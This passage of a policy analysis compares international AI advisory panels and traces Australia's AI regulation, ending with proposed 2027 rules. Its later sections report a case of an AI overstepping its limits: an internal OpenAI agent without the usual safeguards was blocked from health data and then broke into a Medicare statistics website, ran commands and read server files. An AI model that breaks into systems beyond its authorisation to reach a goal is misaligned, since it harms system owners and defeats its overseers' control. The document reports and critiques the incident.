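The safety report covers the risks of general-purpose AI in more depth, and its team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the yearly schedule proved too slow. The UN panel covers more subjects, including farming, languages and jobs, and speaks to more countries. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries could vote on the panel's members and can question its co-chairs in the General Assembly, which gives the panel a legitimacy that an invitation-only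 summit lacks. However, the Dialogue's meetings in Geneva and New York are expensive to reach, and some delegates may not get visas.

### What a legal trigger adds

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct link to a regulator than the UN's. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects experts to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. These experts must be independent of AI developers, so the four UN panel members who work for large technology companies would probably not qualify if their employers develop AI.

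| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Scientists, with advisers nominated by governments | Experts selected by the Commission |
| What they produce | Yearly reports and briefs | Yearly reports and occasional updates | Technical advice and formal alerts |
| Access to company data | Whatever companies share | Whatever companies share | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
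| What happens next | A presentation to governments | Governments may use it | The Commission may investigate |

The EU panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert* under Article 90 of the Act. The panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk". The panel must name a contact at the company and give the facts and its reasons.

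Suppose experts find that a model on sale in Europe gives untrained people working instructions for shutting down a hospital's network. The UN panel could only write a brief. The EU panel could alert the AI Office, and the Commission could then demand documents, test the model and require the company to reduce the risk. If necessary, it could restrict the model or take it off the European market. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

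The trigger is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, and it can open an investigation without one. An alert does put a specific accusation before a named office and provide a legal route to the company's data. If officials did nothing and the model later caused harm, they could hardly claim they hadn't been warned.

It is unclear whether the EU panel has ever sent an alert. An alert before 2 August 2026 could have achieved little, because the Commission had no enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the Act until then. An alert about the Hugging Face break-in, the case that worried the UN panel most, might also have failed, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents and the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

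The UN can't copy the EU's trigger, because it has no regulator to receive an alert. But when the General Assembly decides on the panel's future, possibly in the session that begins in September 2027, it could invite every government at the Dialogue to reply in writing to the panel's main findings within six months, even if only to disagree. It could also let the panel publish a list of the data it had requested from companies and name the companies that refused. Neither step would force anyone to act, and the United States would probably not reply, but the public could at least see which ministers had ignored the report.

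## Australia drops planned AI rules and relies on existing law

Australia has reversed its policy on AI rules twice in about two years. In September 2024 the government proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, which a temporary group of experts had helped to develop. It was also recruiting a permanent advisory body. By December 2025 it had dropped both the guardrails and the advisory body and chosen to rely on existing law. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, the government promised a safety regulator and compulsory rules for AI companies.

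### Ten guardrails

In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. It appointed a temporary AI Expert Group, with specialists in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values. Accounts of the group's influence differ slightly. The research centre ADM+S, which had three members in the group, wrote in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* that the group "led the development" of the proposed guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it developed them "in consultation with" the group.

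The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed the ten guardrails in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to manage its risks, test it, ensure humans could intervene, tell people when AI affected a decision about them, let them challenge the result, and keep records. They would also have had to certify that they complied, which would have put the burden of proof on them.

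The department planned to have companies judge risk from the severity of possible harm to people's rights, health or legal position, to groups, and to society. The EU instead lists high-risk uses one by one. The most capable general-purpose models would have formed a separate category, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

The department offered three ways to make the guardrails law. Parliament could add them to existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that set common rules for existing regulators to apply, or pass an Australian AI Act. So the government could have kept the guardrails without an AI Act.

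It also wrote that the current system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and it named four gaps:

- Many laws assume that humans take actions and make decisions, which makes it unclear who is responsible when an AI system does.
- People and regulators often can't get the information they need to show that AI caused harm.
- Few rules apply while a company is developing a model.
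- Remedies can be missing or indirect, and rights are hard to use when proof is difficult.

### The advisory body that never met

The government announced the permanent advisory body in 2024 and included it in an A$21.6 million budget package for AI. According to documents released under a Senate order and reported on by the trade magazine Information Age, the department received 275 applications and had chosen 12 people by February 2025. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, asked the 12 for paperwork, and they heard nothing for six months.

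Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May 2025. In August an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser approved telling only the 12 on the shortlist. The department would deal with the other 263 "on a case-by-case basis" if they asked.

The government appointed nobody, though by then the process had taken 15 months and cost A$188,337, or about A$15,700 for each person on the shortlist. It spent the money on advertising, recruitment, background checks and advice on running the process fairly.

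Officials received a script in case the nominees asked for an explanation. They were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI", and to attribute the 15 months to a "rigorous and comprehensive process". A spokesperson later said publicly that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the advisory body.

The private and public explanations match, but neither is convincing, because a fast-changing technology is normally a reason to want more expert advice. The change of minister is a likelier explanation. Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that Husic drove the work on the guardrails and that it "evaporated" when Ayres took over. The timing fits, although the reported documents don't include Ayres's own reasons.

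A$188,337 is a small loss for a national government. The missing advice probably mattered more, because the government dropped its main AI proposal when the permanent body could have been commenting on it.

### The case for existing law

The National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed that Australia would have no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails, as the law firm MinterEllison explains in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, calls established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator handles AI in its own field, and the government adds targeted laws where it finds a need, as it had already done by making non-consensual deepfakes a crime. The government repeated this position in April 2026 in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence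 AI Government response*.

The change followed advice from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. According to Information Age, the commission recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails and pass new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

That estimate can't show whether the guardrails were worth having, because it measures the benefit of AI and not the cost of the rules. If the guardrails had reduced the gain by 1%, they would have cost about A$1.2 billion over the decade, and a 10% reduction would have cost A$11.6 billion. They might also have increased the gain, since the department argued in 2024 that low public trust was slowing AI adoption.

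The better argument for existing law is that it usually forbids a harm however somebody causes it. Lawyers, for example, must check their citations wherever they come from. A statute written about chatbots in 2023 could easily have missed the agents that were browsing the web and running code by 2026. The EU had this problem with its AI Act, which was first drafted before ChatGPT appeared.

Existing regulators also know their fields. Australia's medicines regulator already oversees AI in medical device software, and a new AI agency would need years to learn as much. The Treasury reviewed consumer law in 2025 and found that it protects buyers of AI products as well as buyers of ordinary goods, with only minor points to clarify. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, welcomed this search for gaps before writing new law.

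### The case for a law that can adapt

Another expert quoted by IDM compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules, where "some parts apply, but most of the risks fly straight past". The comparison overstates the problem for consumer law, given what the Treasury found, but it may be fair for AI agents that act on their own.

In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) make the more practical objection that general law adapts through court cases, and Australia has had almost none about AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. A principle that could cover AI doesn't help a business much until a judge has applied it. American courts have had far more chatbot cases, but the main questions there are still open. The department admits in the plan that businesses are often unsure about liability and that this can slow responsible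 innovation.

A new law can also be flexible. Bello y Villarino and Fraser point to South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, whose recent AI laws mainly give governments powers to respond when they think it necessary. Australia's framework option could have worked similarly, with parliament setting general duties and regulators updating the details. For example, the law could have kept the same duty to test for dangerous abilities while regulators revised the tests as chatbots became agents.

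This answers the objection that AI statutes become outdated, but it makes the law less predictable. Businesses can't tell from a broad statute exactly what they will have to do, and a minister can tighten or loosen the details without a vote. The authors want predictability above all, and a flexible law provides it only if governments use the flexibility sparingly.

### Three gaps put to the test

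The department's gaps are a better test of the two arguments than general claims about flexibility.

Suppose a letting agent uses AI to score rental applications, and the system gives lower scores to people with foreign surnames. Discrimination law already forbids this. But a rejected applicant doesn't know about the scores, so she has no reason to complain and no evidence to support a complaint. The guardrails would have required the agent to tell her about the AI, let her challenge the result and keep records.

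A new privacy rule will help the applicant a little. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that, under the privacy regulator's guidance, human review of the output doesn't exempt a decision from the rule. This guidance is stricter than the advice US agencies received on hiring software. But a privacy policy would tell the applicant only that the agent uses such software, not how it scored her.

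Existing law has the right prohibition but lacks the means to enforce it. Parliament could fix this without an AI Act, for instance by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, as the EU's new product liability law does.

Responsibility is harder to sort out when several organisations are involved. Suppose a tenants' advice service runs a chatbot that a software firm built on another company's model. The chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she has missed the deadline to appeal against her eviction, and she loses her home. To win a negligence case, she has to show which of the three organisations was careless, and each can blame the other two. The guardrails would have settled in advance that the model's developer dealt with the risks of foreseeable uses and the advice service with the risks of its own use, and each organisation would have had to share what the others needed to know.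 A court might eventually divide responsibility in much the same way, but only after the eviction and if she could afford to sue.

Existing law is weakest while a company is still developing a model. A law that punishes harm gives a regulator little to enforce before harm has occurred, and the department acknowledged in 2024 that few Australian rules applied at this stage. The guardrails would have required developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous abilities, but they focused on what a company had to do before putting a system on the market, so they too might not have covered a model that was never released.

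### An institute inside the department

In place of the advisory body, the government created the AI Safety Institute within the industry department. The institute tests advanced models and studies the risks that can come from how developers build them. It shares what it learns with ministers and regulators, who decide whether to act. Regulators also tell the institute about gaps in their laws. Under the plan, it can't make rules or fine anyone.

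The institute has full-time technical staff who can test a model's abilities, which the advisory body's dozen part-time members could only have read about. It also belongs to an international network of similar bodies that test models together. But Fraser puts its budget at A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and doubts that this is enough for everything the government expects of it.

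In exchange, the government lost some independence in the advice it gets. The institute's staff work for a department that also wants to attract investment in data centres. The plan commits the institute to publishing safety research, but not its advice to ministers. An outside professor could publicly criticise the decision to drop the guardrails without risking her job. Members of the advisory body wouldn't have been completely independent either, since ministers were choosing them, but most would presumably have had other employers.

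The government could have both the institute and a small outside panel that reviews the institute's work each year and publishes its opinion. The department has already paid to vet a shortlist of 12 people.

### A change of direction before the breach

The government had begun moving back towards regulation before it learned about OpenAI's agent. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new Office of AI and compulsory rules for large data centres, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). Those rules covered electricity and water, not dangerous models.

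In mid-2026 a group of ministers also published a list of AI safety priorities. The list included a "digital duty of care" for online services, further privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as prices based on surveillance of the buyer, and a framework for automated decisions by government.

Fraser says most of these measures are old policies that the government had put off. It had promised the duty of care in late 2024. A royal commission had recommended the framework for automated decisions in July 2023, after the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used an automated system to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Fraser still sees promise in the duty of care, which could require AI companies to prevent foreseeable harm from their services. Such a duty might combine the strengths of both sides' arguments, because it would apply before anyone is hurt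 and wouldn't depend on a definition of today's technology.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

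This account comes from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

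It took almost three months for the Australian government to hear about the breach.

| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival until staff noticed it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
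| From the email's arrival until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | From 10 September | Nine days |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It later told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

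The government was slow too. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to monitor new AI risks and share what it learns across government, but it was among the last to hear about this one. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures worked for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed for a novel incident like this. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they didn't consider the wider consequences early enough.

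### Whether existing law covered it

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the review to examine whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. The government's response suggests that they were not. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

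The likely difficulty is intention. A person who broke into the portal in the same way could face charges, but hacking offences generally require that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, and nobody can put an AI model on trial. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seemed to be referring to this when he said that no one should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The problem fits the first gap the department named in 2024, which was laws that assume a human is acting. A court might still have found OpenAI responsible, but no court has considered the question.

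Existing law also did little about the late warning. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but these files belonged to Services Australia, and OpenAI found no sign that personal information was involved. The breach therefore supports the government's 2024 finding of gaps more than its 2025 confidence in existing law. It doesn't show that the guardrails would have prevented the breach, because the agent was an American company's internal model and was not on the market.

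### The rules proposed for 2027

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach security and safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The government intends to put these powers into law in early 2027 as part of national AI standards.

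Some of the commitments are weaker than the announcement suggested. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory incident reporting and explore changes to criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. In the Medicare case, the prosecutor could point out that the agent had live internet access and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the conduct wasn't harmful enough, since Albanese called its direct effects minor.

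Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. But the threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to keep quiet about an incident nobody else has noticed. The review partly acknowledged this by suggesting protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. The law could protect companies that report within days and punish those that hide what they know.

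A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem in June. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, OpenAI would have had to warn Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the limit would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI recorded the breach. That would require a law making companies monitor their agents during training and testing. One of the six duties the government is considering, security controls at every stage of development, could include such monitoring.

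The new regulator will also need people who can judge whether a company's controls work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for them. The review suggested exchanging staff with frontier AI companies, which would bring in expertise quickly but could leave officials checking the work of former or future colleagues. The government should at least bar officials from assessing a company they recently worked for.

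The September 2026 consultation paper proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, alongside rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more. If the conditions apply only to training in Australia, they will not cover a model that a company trains and tests in the United States. To cover such models, the government would have to impose the duties on companies that sell AI services to Australians, wherever they train their models.

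Albanese again gave no direct answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws. To cover that incident, the bill, which has not yet reached parliament, would have to apply to unreleased models and foreign developers. It would also have to make a break-in reportable even if nobody is hurt, which California's law generally does not do.
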